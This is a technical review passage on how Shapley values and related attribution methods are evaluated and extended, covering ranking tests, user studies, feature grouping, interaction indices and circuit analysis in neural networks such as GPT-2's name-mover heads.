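Researchers often compare methods with tests that use the scores only to rank the features. An insertion test starts with no features, adds them from the highest score to the lowest, and records how quickly the model's output returns to its original value. A deletion test starts with all the features and removes them in the same order. In both tests, the scores do well if the output changes quickly at the start.

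Both tests evaluate v on a nested series of coalitions. If S_k contains the k highest-ranked features, one version of the insertion test computes

total error = sum, for k from 1 to d, of | v(N) − v(S_k) |

where a lower total is better. Coalition values are therefore the standard by which the test judges the scores. The sizes of the scores don't matter, and neither does efficiency, since doubling every score would leave the ranking unchanged.

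In the duplicate example, the Shapley values rank the holiday first, followed by the two temperature columns, for a total error of 6 + 0 + 0 = 6. The best order is one temperature column, then the holiday, then the other temperature column, which has a total error of 4. No scores that satisfy symmetry can produce this order, because they give the two temperature columns equal scores and so place them next to each other in the ranking.

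Kwon and Zou (2022), in *WeightedSHAP*, used this total error to argue that the Shapley value is suboptimal. They derived exact formulas for linear models with normally distributed features and looked for cases where the Shapley value ranks the wrong feature first. One of their models is 0.5·x1 + x2, where both features have mean 0 and variance 1 and their correlation is 0.6. Their formulas give the following result for x1 = 1 and x2 = 0:

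| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected output if only this feature is known | 1.1 | 0 |
| Distance from the actual output of 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value | 0.8 | −0.3 |

The Shapley value ranks feature 1 first, but feature 2 does better on the test. The Shapley value isn't obviously wrong here. The average output is 0, so knowing feature 2 alone doesn't change the expected output, and feature 2 does better only because feature 1 overshoots.

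WeightedSHAP still averages a feature's marginal contributions, but it does not have to give every coalition size the same total weight. It tries several sets of weights, including one that counts only the feature's value on its own and one that counts only the effect of removing it from the full coalition, and keeps the set that does best on a chosen test. The resulting scores are not guaranteed to satisfy efficiency.

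In a simulation with 100 features and a correlation of 0.6 between every pair, the total error was 1.65 for Shapley values, 1.49 for values by removal and 0.77 for WeightedSHAP. The removal values did well when computed with exact formulas but were the hardest to estimate from samples, which is a reason to mix several coalition sizes. On eight real datasets, WeightedSHAP recovered the predictions with fewer features than Shapley values did. In fraud detection, for example, it reached an AUC (area under the ROC curve) of 0.995 with 14 features, a level the Shapley ranking never reached.

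These results are less surprising than they look. Kwon and Zou chose the weights to minimize the error they then measured, and equal weights were among the options, so WeightedSHAP could hardly do worse than equal weights on that measure. They acknowledge that researchers have no agreed standard for judging feature scores. The experiments still show that someone who wants to recover a prediction from a few features should not assume that the Shapley ranking is best.

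### Do good test results help people?

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues checked whether tests of this kind predict what people find useful. They computed Shapley values from eight characteristic functions, using five datasets on financial, income and health risks. Thirty-seven people, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of cases shown with one of the eight kinds of scores or with no explanation, and the display was always the same.

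The table shows four of the eight versions. Accuracy and confidence are odds ratios relative to no explanation, so 1 means no difference. Clarity compares each version with the average.

| Treatment of hidden features | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 0.11 | 0.88 | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Drawn from cases with a chosen range of outputs | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |
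| Each drawn separately from the data | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional average | 0.16 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |

The two versions with the best deletion and insertion results were the ones people found least clear. None of the usual test measures was associated with greater clarity or confidence. Scores concentrated on a few features, which researchers often assume are easier to understand, were associated with lower confidence.

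None of the eight versions reliably improved accuracy, but all eight estimates for confidence were above 1, and three were about 1.5. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, meaning that people rely on a system more than its performance justifies. Higher confidence without better decisions is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that people followed the model more often when it was wrong. The study is strong evidence against choosing a method by its deletion or insertion results alone. It doesn't compare scores with coalition values, because every explanation in it was a set of Shapley values.

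### Scores, rules and removal in user studies

Studies of Anchors come closest to comparing individual scores with sets of features. Anchors are if-then rules, which Ribeiro and colleagues had found more helpful than linear scores for predicting a model's behaviour. Hase and Bansal (2020) tested this with stricter controls in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. In their study, 32 trained undergraduates first studied examples without explanations and predicted the model's output for other cases, then saw explanations of the same examples and predicted again. They had to answer every time, so a rule that rarely applied had no advantage.

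On census data, participants' accuracy was about 71% before they saw explanations. LIME scores raised it by 11 percentage points and Anchors by 5, but only LIME's improvement was statistically significant. On film reviews, neither had a clear effect. Each estimate has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the study doesn't establish that LIME is better than Anchors. Participants' ratings of the explanations also didn't predict how much the explanations helped them.

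A larger study seems to give clearer evidence for scores. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, showed 438 people, most of them new to machine learning, seven loan decisions by a model that favoured men. Each person saw one of six explanation displays. Comprehension averaged 41.2 points with LIME, about 39 with two SHAP plots and 23.0 with Anchors. People who understood the model better also trusted it less, apparently because they noticed its bias, which is a practical benefit of a readable explanation.

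But the comprehension questions asked whether the model would approve the loan, which feature had the most predictive power, and which features pushed towards yes or no. The last two are about individual features, so a list of scores answers them directly and a rule doesn't. If the questions had asked which features were enough to guarantee the decision, the rules would have had the advantage. The study supports the undisputed claim that scores work well for questions about single features.

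Rago and colleagues used the cancer calculator to compare Shapley values with values by removal among 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. Both groups said they understood and trusted the values by removal more. However, some participants saw these values as text, while the Shapley values always came as a chart. When both came as charts, neither group reported understanding one significantly better than the other, and only the students trusted the values by removal significantly more.

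The researchers also asked participants to pick the correct definition of the numbers from four options. For Shapley values, both groups did about as well as chance. For values by removal, only the medical students did clearly better than chance, and the difference between the two methods wasn't significant. This fits earlier findings that many data scientists misunderstand SHAP scores. It also suggests that a simple definition isn't enough for people to understand a number.

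Smaller findings are mixed. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a study of loan decisions, 12 participants called rules useful and easy to understand, and 12 complained that the rules gave no reasoning. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, lists positive, insignificant and negative effects of feature-based explanations on trust.

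None of these studies compares Shapley values with coalition values. Anchors come closest, but a rule identifies a sufficient group and doesn't give the value of any other group. A fair test would give some people the scores (3, 3, 4), others the same scores with their error, and others a few coalition values. Everyone would then say how important the holiday is and how much the forecast would change if the kiosk lost both temperature readings.

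## Are there summaries between one score per feature and one value per coalition?

For a model with 20 features, there are 20 Shapley values, while the characteristic function contains 1,048,575 values, one for each nonempty coalition. An analyst who finds the scores too crude and the full function too long can merge features into a few players, report interactions alongside the individual scores, or fit a short formula that approximates all the coalition values.

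### Groups as players

The simplest option is to sort the features into groups before calculating anything. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, in *Efficient and simple prediction explanations with groupShapley*, put each feature in exactly one group and apply the usual Shapley formula with groups as the players, so only coalitions made of whole groups need to be evaluated. Sorting fifty features into five groups reduces the number of coalitions from about 10^15 to 32.

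One of their examples is a random forest that uses 23 features to predict whether a driver will make an insurance claim. The feature groups are personal information, track record and car details. For a 60-year-old doctor with a red sports car and three recent claims, personal information lowers the predicted risk, the track record raises it, and the car raises it slightly. These three numbers are easy to read, but they don't show whether the claims or some other part of the track record raised the predicted risk.

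In genetics, computing a score for each gene may be infeasible. Jullum et al. explained a model of inflammatory bowel disease built on data from 127 patients and thousands of genes. They grouped the genes using published sets of related genes and kept the 23 sets that their model used. Even with these sets as the players, there are more than eight million coalitions, so they sampled 5,000.

In the duplicate example, the two temperature columns form one natural group and the holiday forms the other. These groups score 6 and 4, which are also their coalition values. If the Celsius column is grouped with the holiday, that group scores 7, as before, rather than its coalition value of 10, because the two temperature columns interact. Merging features can also change the scores of features outside the group. In the three-way game, feature 3's score rises from 2 to 3 when features 1 and 2 count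 as one player.

Merging has a clear advantage over adding up individual scores when the same information can be coded in different ways. Chen, Chen and Ye (2024), in *Why Groups Matter*, give an example from credit scoring. A bank can record late payments as two counts, those under three months late and those over three months late. Or it can record the total and the number over three months late. Their model outputs almost 0 at the baseline and almost 1 if either the late payments or a third feature takes its actual value. The applicant has 40 payments over three months late and none under. The Shapley values, rounded, are:

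| Coding | Late payments, first column | Late payments, second column | Third feature | Sum for late payments | Late payments as one player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under and over three months | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Total and over three months | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

With the second coding, either column alone is enough to make the output 1, so the late payments have two chances to come before the third feature in an ordering. The merged group has one chance under both codings. Chen and colleagues prove that no reversible recoding within a group can change its score.

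### Sharing a group's score among its members

The Owen value restores a score for each feature. It first divides the total among the groups, then divides each group's share among its members, using the Shapley value at both stages. This is the same as averaging marginal contributions over orders in which the members of a group always join one directly after another. With groups {1, 2} and {3}, feature 1 gets

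Owen(1) = ¼ × [ v(1) + (v(1, 2) − v(2)) + (v(1, 3) − v(3)) + (v(1, 2, 3) − v(2, 3)) ]

In the duplicate example, this is (6 + 0 + 6 + 0) / 4 = 3, and all three Owen values equal the Shapley values. In the three-way game, features 1 and 2 get 1.5 each and feature 3 gets 3. The scores still add up to 6, but the three interchangeable features no longer have equal scores, because only two of them share a group.

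For twenty features in five groups of four, computing the Owen values of one group's members requires 256 coalition values, one for each pairing of the 16 combinations of the other groups with the 16 subsets of the group itself. Computing them for all five groups requires at most 1,280. But like the Shapley value, the Owen value does not directly measure the importance of a group that cuts across the chosen ones.

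### Who chooses the groups?

Jullum and colleagues recommend groups with a practical meaning over groups based on statistical dependence, which they consider hard to learn from. But the choice of groups determines what the explanation can reveal. For example, their group for personal information includes gender, so its score can't show how much gender contributed to a premium or a refusal. They suggest keeping a feature of particular interest as a separate player.

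Miroshnikov and colleagues, by contrast, group dependent features to keep marginal explanations stable between models with nearly identical predictions. This stability guarantee is only approximate if the groups remain weakly dependent on one another. Summing individual scores has the same guarantee only under a further condition, such as the model being additive across the groups.

This stability doesn't extend to the scores of a group's members. Three kiosk models make identical forecasts but use the temperature columns differently. The group scores 6 in all three, but under the marginal average the Owen values of the Celsius and Fahrenheit columns are 6 and 0 in the first model, 0 and 6 in the second, and 60 and −54 in the third. Grouping can also lose too much detail. If most public holidays fell in summer, grouping by dependence might put all three kiosk features into one group, and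 the owner would learn nothing new from its score of 10.

*Shapley Sets* (Sivill and Flach, 2023) uses the characteristic function to choose the groups. The method looks for the smallest groups that don't interact with each other and reports the coalition value of each. These values add up to v(N) without any rule for sharing, and they equal the Shapley values when the groups are the players. In the duplicate example, the temperature columns together get 6 and the holiday gets 4. In the additive twin, the three features stay separate, with values of 3, 3 and 4. The conditional average produces the first game and the marginal average produces the second, so comparing the two results shows that the temperature columns interact in the data but not in the model.

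To test whether two sets A and B interact, the method checks whether

| v(A and B together) − v(A) − v(B) | > ε

for a small threshold ε. If a feature interacts with the set of remaining features, the method splits that set in half and tests each half, until it has found the individual features responsible. The number of tests grows only slightly faster than the number of features, in proportion to d log d, whereas exact scores for predefined groups take exponentially many coalition values as the number of groups grows.

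This search can miss an interaction that doesn't appear in smaller sets. In the three-way game, feature 1 interacts with features 2 and 3 together but with neither alone, so the halving step would find no interaction and leave three separate features worth 0 each. The correct grouping puts all the features in one group, and Sivill and Flach acknowledge that a single group is of little use as an explanation. They also found that the groups varied considerably with the threshold when they used the conditional average, because it is hard to say how much correlation should count as an interaction.

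Sivill and Flach's tests on artificial functions overstate the method's advantage because they defined the correct answer for each feature as the value of its whole group. By that standard, any method that divides the value among the members is wrong. The method made no errors on three functions with seven features, while exact Shapley values had average errors between 0.34 and 1.14.

### How important are the genes?

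Researchers can also restrict the order in which groups join. Van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) did so in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, using data from 845 patients with colorectal cancer, with 253 recorded events such as relapses. They trained their models on 676 patients and tested them on the other 169.

The activity of 500 genes formed one player. An established molecular subtype and a prediction of the tumour's stage from the genes, both summaries of the genetic data, were two separate players. The other players were the actual stage, age, gender and the site of the tumour. The C-index measured performance as the share of comparable pairs of patients for whom the model correctly predicts who relapses first. Guessing gives 0.5, and the best model reached 0.754.

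Without any genetic data, the C-index fell only to 0.731. Someone might conclude from this loss of 0.023 that the genes hardly matter. The Shapley values give a different impression:

| Contribution to the C-index | All orders | Genes before stage |
|---|---|---|
| All genetic data | 0.130 | 0.173 |
| Tumour stage | 0.091 | 0.062 |
| Age, gender and site | 0.033 | 0.019 |
| Total above 0.5 | 0.254 | 0.254 |

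The last column gives *asymmetric* Shapley values, which use the causal ordering that Frye and two colleagues had proposed. Genes can influence how far a tumour has advanced, so the genetic players must all join before the tumour's stage. This happens in a quarter of the 5,040 possible orders. The two genetic summaries together were significantly associated with the outcome under the asymmetric scores (p = 0.007) but not under the symmetric ones (p = 0.10).

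van de Wiel and colleagues call the small loss from removal misleading, but it answers a practical question. A hospital that already records the stage should expect little improvement in its predictions from adding the genetic data. The larger numbers describe how to credit the information that genes and stage share, and they depend on the assumed direction of influence. They are also sums over three genetic players, so a single player containing all the genetic data could score differently. The researchers themselves warn against reading the scores as causal effects without further assumptions.

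### Reporting pairs as well as single features

One can also keep every feature separate and add numbers for the interactions between them. Twenty features have 190 pairs, so a report on features and pairs contains 20 + 190 = 210 numbers. Including sets of three raises the total to 1,350.

The most direct summary of this kind lists the dividends of all single features and pairs. These reproduce every coalition value in the duplicate example, which has no larger interactions. In the three-way game, however, these dividends are all zero. The list would make it look as if no feature matters, even though the dividend of the full set, which it omits, accounts for the entire output of 6.

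The Shapley interaction index avoids this by also looking at pairs in the presence of other features. For features i and j and a set T of others, let

I(i, j | T) = v(T with i and j) − v(T with i) − v(T with j) + v(T)

This measures how much adding j changes i's contribution. The index averages this change over all sets T, giving each size of T the same total weight. In the three-way game, the change is 0 when the third feature is absent and 6 when it is present, so each pair has an index of 3.

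Faith-Shap approximates the characteristic function instead. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, choose the numbers for features and pairs that minimize the weighted squared error over all coalitions, with the same weights and constraints that produce the Shapley values when only single features are allowed. The results for both games are:

| Report | Duplicate example: features | Duplicate example: pair 1, 2 | Three-way game: each feature | Three-way game: each pair |
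|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividends | 6, 6, 4 | −6 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley values and interaction index | 3, 3, 4 | −6 | 2 | 3 |
| Faith-Shap | 6, 6, 4 | −6 | −1 | 3 |

(The other two pairs in the duplicate example are 0 in every row.)

Each of the three reports is enough to recover every coalition's value in the duplicate example, but the calculation differs. With dividends or Faith-Shap, a group's value is the sum of all the numbers within the group. With Shapley values and interaction indices, it is the sum of the members' Shapley values minus half of each interaction between a member and an outsider. For features 1 and 3, this gives 3 + 4 − ½ × (−6) = 10. Adding the interactions inside the group to the Shapley values would count them twice, because the two members' values each already include half of the interaction between them.

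For the three-way game, the last two reports both imply values of −1 for a single feature, 1 for a pair and 6 for the full set. The correct values are 0, 0 and 6. Both reports are much closer than the additive approximation, which gives 2 for a feature and 4 for a pair, but they still assign nonzero values to groups that have no effect.

### How large do interactions need to be?

A game has order k, or is k-additive, if it has no interactions among more than k features. The duplicate example has order 2 and the three-way game has order 3. *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games* (Pelegrina, Kolpaczki and Hüllermeier, 2026) fits such games to a sample of coalition values to estimate Shapley values quickly.

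The researchers tested orders 1 to 4 on games with 9 to 14 features, from passenger survival on the Titanic to image classification. With orders 1 and 2, the estimates approached the correct Shapley values slowly as the sample grew. Order 3 was usually the best compromise, since order 4 needs more coalition values before the fit is unique. The researchers conclude that pairs are not enough to describe how features work together in these games. They also cite Bordt and von Luxburg, who found that larger interactions barely exist in explanations of single predictions, so the right order probably depends on the model and the question.

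Accurate Shapley values don't show that the order is high enough to describe groups. Pelegrina and colleagues prove that fitting a game of order 1, 2 or 3 to *all* coalition values gives the exact Shapley values for any true game. In the approximation of the three-way game, each feature gets −1 plus half of each of its two pair effects of 3. This gives the correct Shapley value of 2, although the values of single features and pairs are wrong.

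They suggest choosing k by fitting several orders to the same sample and stopping when a higher order brings little improvement. An explanation of groups should be checked by comparing the predicted and actual values of coalitions that weren't used in the fit. With twenty features, fitting order 3 requires at least about 1,350 coalition values, and a user would probably see only the largest interactions.

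### Few interactions of any size

A limit on order removes every large interaction, including the few that may matter. An alternative is to allow interactions of any size but assume that most are zero. One way to do this is to write the game as a Fourier series. Let s_i be −1 if feature i is known and +1 if it is hidden. The duplicate example becomes

v = 6.5 − 1.5 × s_1 − 1.5 × s_2 − 1.5 × s_1 × s_2 − 2 × s_3

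which has five terms out of a possible eight. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, look for such short formulas in language models with up to about a thousand inputs, such as the words of a long text. They run the model on many partly hidden versions of the text, then use a decoding technique from communications engineering to work out which few terms explain the outputs. Their formulas reconstructed the models' outputs up to 20% more faithfully than individual scores did.

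SPEX needs tens of thousands of model calls, which is far fewer than 2^1000 but still a lot of computation for a large model. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) report a similar improvement over individual scores with about a tenth of the calls. They observed that when an interaction among many features matters, interactions among subsets of those features usually matter too. They therefore train a collection of decision trees to imitate the model's responses when parts of the input are hidden, and extract the interactions from the trees.

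A game can look sparse when written one way and not another. The three-way game has a single non-zero dividend, but all eight of its Fourier terms are non-zero. A formula that reconstructs outputs well on average can still be wrong about the group someone asks about, so that group's value is worth checking with one more model call.

### Transforming the values

She (2025), in *Beyond Additivity*, proposes a different kind of short formula, called Sparse Isotonic Shapley Regression. It assumes that the coalition values would be additive on another scale:

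T(v(S)) ≈ sum of γ(i) over i in S

The method learns an increasing function T from the coalition values and allows at most a chosen number of the scores γ(i) to be nonzero. It alternates between adjusting T and adjusting the scores. If coalition values combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle, for example, a T that squares them makes them additive.

In simulations with three relevant features out of 10 to 25, the method found all three in every run at low and moderate noise. At the highest noise level, it found 81% of the relevant features with 10 features in total and 62% with 25. This measure doesn't penalize selecting irrelevant features, and the method could select more than three features.

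On data from prostate cancer patients, ordinary Shapley values ranked invasion of the seminal vesicles third among eight predictors of tumour volume, with more than 10% of the total, while the new method gave it almost nothing. She considers the lower value correct because standard variable selection methods drop the variable and its p-value in the full regression is 0.6. But these checks mostly measure what the variable adds to the other predictors. They support a low value when importance is measured by removing the variable, but don't show whether it predicts well alone.

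The method shortens the description to one score per feature and one curve for T. It doesn't save any model calls, since it takes all 2^d coalition values as input, which is more than 33 million for 25 features.

No curve T can make the duplicate example additive. Celsius alone is worth 6, and so are both temperature columns together, so T gives them the same transformed value and the Fahrenheit column's score would have to be zero. By the same argument, the Celsius column's score would also have to be zero, even though either column alone is worth 6. Raising values to a high power comes close for the temperature columns, because the sum, once converted back, is barely larger than the largest value in it. But the same curve has to apply to independent features too, and this one would make temperature and holiday together worth about 6 instead of 10.

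### Scores designed for redundancy

Two recent methods keep one score per feature but do not average over redundant cases in the usual way. One raises the scores of the temperature columns, and the other lowers them.

Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, want to select features that others can't replace. They take a feature's smallest marginal contribution instead of its average:

MinShap(i) = minimum, over all coalitions S without i, of [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

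In the duplicate example, each temperature column adds nothing once the other is present, so the scores are (0, 0, 4). Someone who keeps only features with positive scores would lose both temperature columns and the 6 crates they explain.

The method relies on null monotonicity, the condition that a feature that adds nothing to some coalition also adds nothing to any larger one. Under this condition, a feature's minimum is zero exactly when its value by removal is zero. The three-way game breaks the condition because each feature adds nothing when it joins first and 6 when it joins last. MinShap would give all three features zero, although the output depends on each of them. Zheng and Raskutti prove that the condition holds for predictive performance if, among other things, no dependence in the data cancels out by coincidence.

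MinShap and removal should select the same features, but calculating the minimum has an advantage when estimating from limited data. In simulations with 20 features and 3,000 cases, Zheng and Raskutti used 50 random orders and measured how much the selected features overlapped between repeated runs. The overlap was between 0.78 and 0.98 for MinShap, depending on the model, and between 0.67 and 0.74 for ordinary removal. Repeating the removal method on many subsamples made it about as stable as MinShap, but took longer. MinShap still requires about 1,000 fitted models for 50 orders of 20 features. Using more orders can make it reject useful features, because the minimum of many noisy estimates tends to be too low.

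Chang, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games*, have the opposite concern. They think that Shapley values undervalue features whose role overlaps with that of others. Their score, Aggregated Positive Interactions (API), starts with the feature's value alone and adds only positive interactions:

API(i) = v(i) + sum, over all j and T, of w(T) × max(0, I(i, j | T))

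Here j is any other feature, T is any set without i and j, and w(T) is 1/d divided by the number of ways to choose |T| features from d − 1. Without the maximum, the formula gives the Shapley value. In the duplicate example, the only interaction is negative, so the scores are (6, 6, 4). They add up to 16 crates because the method drops efficiency by design.

| Score | Duplicate example | Three-way game |
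|---|---|---|
| Value alone | 6, 6, 4 | 0, 0, 0 |
| API | 6, 6, 4 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Shapley value | 3, 3, 4 | 2, 2, 2 |
| MinShap | 0, 0, 4 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Value by removal | 0, 0, 4 | 6, 6, 6 |

Chang and colleagues illustrate the supposed undervaluation with two teams of four players, where each team is worth as much as its best member present. The players in one team are worth 4, 1, 1 and 1, and those in the other are worth 7, 6, 6 and 6. The Shapley values of the two best players are 3.25 and 2.5, so the player worth 7 ranks lower, which the researchers find counterintuitive. API gives these two players 4 and 7. But removing the player worth 4 lowers that team's worth by 3, while removing the player worth 7 lowers the other team's by only 1, so the Shapley ranking is reasonable for someone deciding which player the teams can spare.

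The researchers also caution that discarding negative interactions can misrepresent variables in regression problems such as the kiosk forecast, where a decrease in the output is itself meaningful. The API scores for the Celsius column and the holiday add up to 10, the correct value for that pair, but the scores for the two temperature columns add up to 12 when the correct value is 6.

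## Does the choice matter for the internal parts of neural networks?

The players in these summaries have all been a model's inputs, but they can also be parts of the model. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a neural network does through its internal components, such as neurons or attention heads. An attention head is a unit of a language model that carries information from earlier words in a text to later ones. These researchers usually attribute a behaviour to a circuit, which is a set of connected components and therefore a coalition.

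To calculate v(S), one leaves the components in S intact and ablates the rest by replacing their outputs with uninformative values. The value v(S) is the network's performance in this state minus its performance with every component ablated. A solution concept can then divide the total among the components.

### A circuit for choosing a name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, looked for the circuit behind one narrow skill of GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads. In this task, called indirect object identification (IOI), the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The researchers measured performance by the logit difference, the model's raw score for the correct name minus its raw score for the other name. This difference averaged 3.56, and the model gave the correct name the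 higher score in 99.3% of cases.

Their circuit has 26 heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and three "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output. To ablate a head, the researchers replaced its output with its average output over sentences of the same form that contained three unrelated names. This keeps information about grammar but removes information about which name occurs twice. They didn't use zeros instead because later components may rely on a head's average output.

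They tested the circuit in three ways. In the table, C is the circuit, N is the whole network, and K is a set of heads to remove from both.

| Test | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | v(N) − v(C) should be small | 0.46, or 13% of 3.56 |
| Completeness | v(N without K) and v(C without K) should be close for every K within C | Gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of 3.56 |
| Minimality | For each head i in C, adding i to some coalition within C should change its value | At least 1% of 3.56 for every head |

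The duplicate example shows why faithfulness isn't enough. The set {1, 3} is perfectly faithful because it is worth 10, the same as the full set. But it is incomplete, because removing the Celsius column lowers its value to 4, while the full set without that column is still worth 10. The full set {1, 2, 3} passes all three tests, including minimality, because each temperature column adds 6 when the other is absent. Minimality in this sense excludes only dummies, whereas a minimal sufficient set would leave out one of the two temperature columns.

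A full test of completeness would check about 67 million subsets of the 26 heads. When Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, the gaps were small. The gap of 3.09 came from a greedy search for the worst case, so the circuit fails the strictest version of the test. A simpler circuit without some of the heads was more faithful, with a gap of 0.1, but random subsets were enough to show it was incomplete.

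A circuit can also be useful in ways that v(S) doesn't measure. Because the circuit relies on detecting repeated names, the researchers expected the model to struggle if both names occurred twice. In such texts, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% in control text of similar length. The researchers could predict this because they knew what the heads do, which neither coalition values nor Shapley values would have revealed.

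### Backup heads

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Eight other heads, which they called backup name movers, had previously contributed little but now moved the correct name to the output.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this hides the heads' importance. Removing the three name movers lowered a logit difference of 2.57 by only 0.28. Removing the name movers and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. The two temperature columns are an extreme case, since removing either one alone has no effect and removing both has an effect of 6. Adding up the effects of single removals would seriously understate the importance of both the heads and the columns.

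A Shapley value would give the backup heads some credit, as it does with duplicate features. The backup heads are therefore evidence against scoring components by single removals, but not against individual scores in general. They also support reporting the value of the whole group, which can't be determined from single removals.

Gong and colleagues look for such backups by removing a known set of components, then checking which other components do more damage when removed than they did before. They prove that studying each component only in the intact network can fail to distinguish a completely dormant backup from an irrelevant component. The increase in damage equals the sum of all interactions between the candidate and the removed set, so these interactions don't have to be calculated separately. In GPT-2 small, the method ranked a documented backup above another head 94% of the time,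 compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. Adding the heads it found reduced the circuit's incompleteness score from 0.47 to 0.24. However, the method needs a known set to remove. Removing 16 other sets of three heads did similar damage but did not reveal the backups.

Coalition values can't show which group is normally active. If the name movers and the backups could each do the whole task alone, swapping the two groups would leave every coalition value unchanged, so no solution concept could be used to identify which group supplies the name in the intact network. One has to look at the heads' outputs to find out.

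Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure a head's direct effect, the amount its own output adds to the score of the correct next word. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, later parts of the network have made up the other 0.3, which is called self-repair. They found self-repair in several families of models on ordinary text. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from word to word, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

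Self-repair can happen without a backup component. Language models rescale their internal signal before producing an output, and removing a head often makes the signal smaller, so the rescaling amplifies what is left. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to this effect. Self-repair can also come from heads that normally lower the answer's score. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in the IOI task to two such heads, which suppress the name the model is about to predict and have less to suppress when the name movers are removed.

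It is still unclear why networks develop this redundancy. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network, but *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports self-repair in models trained without it. Not every circuit has an obvious backup, either. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers removed the circuits they had found for the concept of animacy in four models, then searched again and found no compact replacement. They note that this doesn't rule out a backup spread over many components.

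### Removing and restoring components

Recent work often uses a simpler test of completeness, which compares the network without the circuit to a fully ablated network. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses this test together with a rescaled measure of faithfulness. In coalition values, the two measures are

faithfulness(C) = v(C) / v(N)

completeness(C) = v(N without C) / v(N)

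Faithfulness and completeness both use only coalition values. Faithfulness measures the importance of the circuit alone, and completeness measures how much is left after removing it. A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness. In the duplicate example, {1, 3} has a faithfulness of 1 but a completeness of 0.6, because the Fahrenheit column still accounts for 6 of the 10 crates.

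The direction of the search also determines which components it can find. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, distinguish between ablating components in an intact network and restoring them in an ablated one. They consider three ways in which components can combine:

| Combination | Matching example | Ablating finds | Restoring finds |
|---|---|---|---|
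| All are necessary (AND) | Three-way game | All components | Some or none |
| Any one is enough (OR) | Two temperature columns | Some or none | All components |
| Effects add up (ADDER) | Additive twin | All components | All components |

Most methods only ablate, so they tend to miss redundant components. Chen and colleagues search both by ablating and by restoring, then compare the results. Connections found only by ablating belong to AND combinations, those found only by restoring belong to OR combinations, and those found by both have additive effects. In their experiments, OR combinations typically linked backup paths for the same function, while AND combinations linked different functions that were all necessary.

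This distinction also explains why the smallest circuit depends on the test. A faithful circuit needs every member of an AND combination but only one member of an OR combination. The reverse holds for a circuit whose removal destroys the behaviour. In the three-way game, for example, removing feature 1 alone reduces the value to 0, but only the full set is faithful.

### Shapley values for neurons and heads

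Comparing sets requires a manageable number of candidates. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) studies Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters, units that each respond to a certain pattern anywhere in an image. There are about 148 million pairs of filters alone. The paper defines v(S) as the classifier's accuracy when every filter outside S gives its average output, then estimates each filter's Shapley value.

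They started with the standard method of sampling random orders and added two shortcuts. They treated further contributions as zero once a coalition had become too small for the classifier to work. They also concentrated their samples on filters whose place in the top 100 was uncertain, since the others didn't need precise estimates. Each shortcut reduced the computation by roughly a factor of ten.

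Most of the Shapley values were close to zero. Removing the ten highest-scoring filters lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top twenty lowered it to 8%. Removing twenty random filters made no difference. This is good evidence that individual scores can be used to find an important group among thousands of components. But the evidence that the group is important comes from the drop in accuracy, which is a coalition value, not from the individual scores. Random filters are also a weak baseline when most filters hardly matter, and the test doesn't show whether removing another set of twenty would lower accuracy as much.

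The same method works for other measures of performance. Ghorbani and Zou used it on a face classifier that was biased against Black women, and found filters whose removal reduced the bias without much loss of accuracy.

Individual scores can also give an overview of a language model. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) estimates Shapley values for all 704 heads of TinyLlama on 500 school maths problems. The most influential heads were in layers 8 to 16 of 22. But the estimates account only for interactions between pairs of heads, so they could misjudge larger redundant groups such as the name movers and their backups. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers used average SHAP values to choose which heads to switch off in programming tasks. So few heads had notable scores that the researchers often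 switched off fewer than their planned maximum.

### More than one circuit

Internal components, like input features, can have several equally small sufficient sets. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that several circuits can reproduce a network's behaviour without error. A single list of scores doesn't show these alternatives. This seems to favour reporting sets, although a network can have many alternative sets even if individual scores describe it well.

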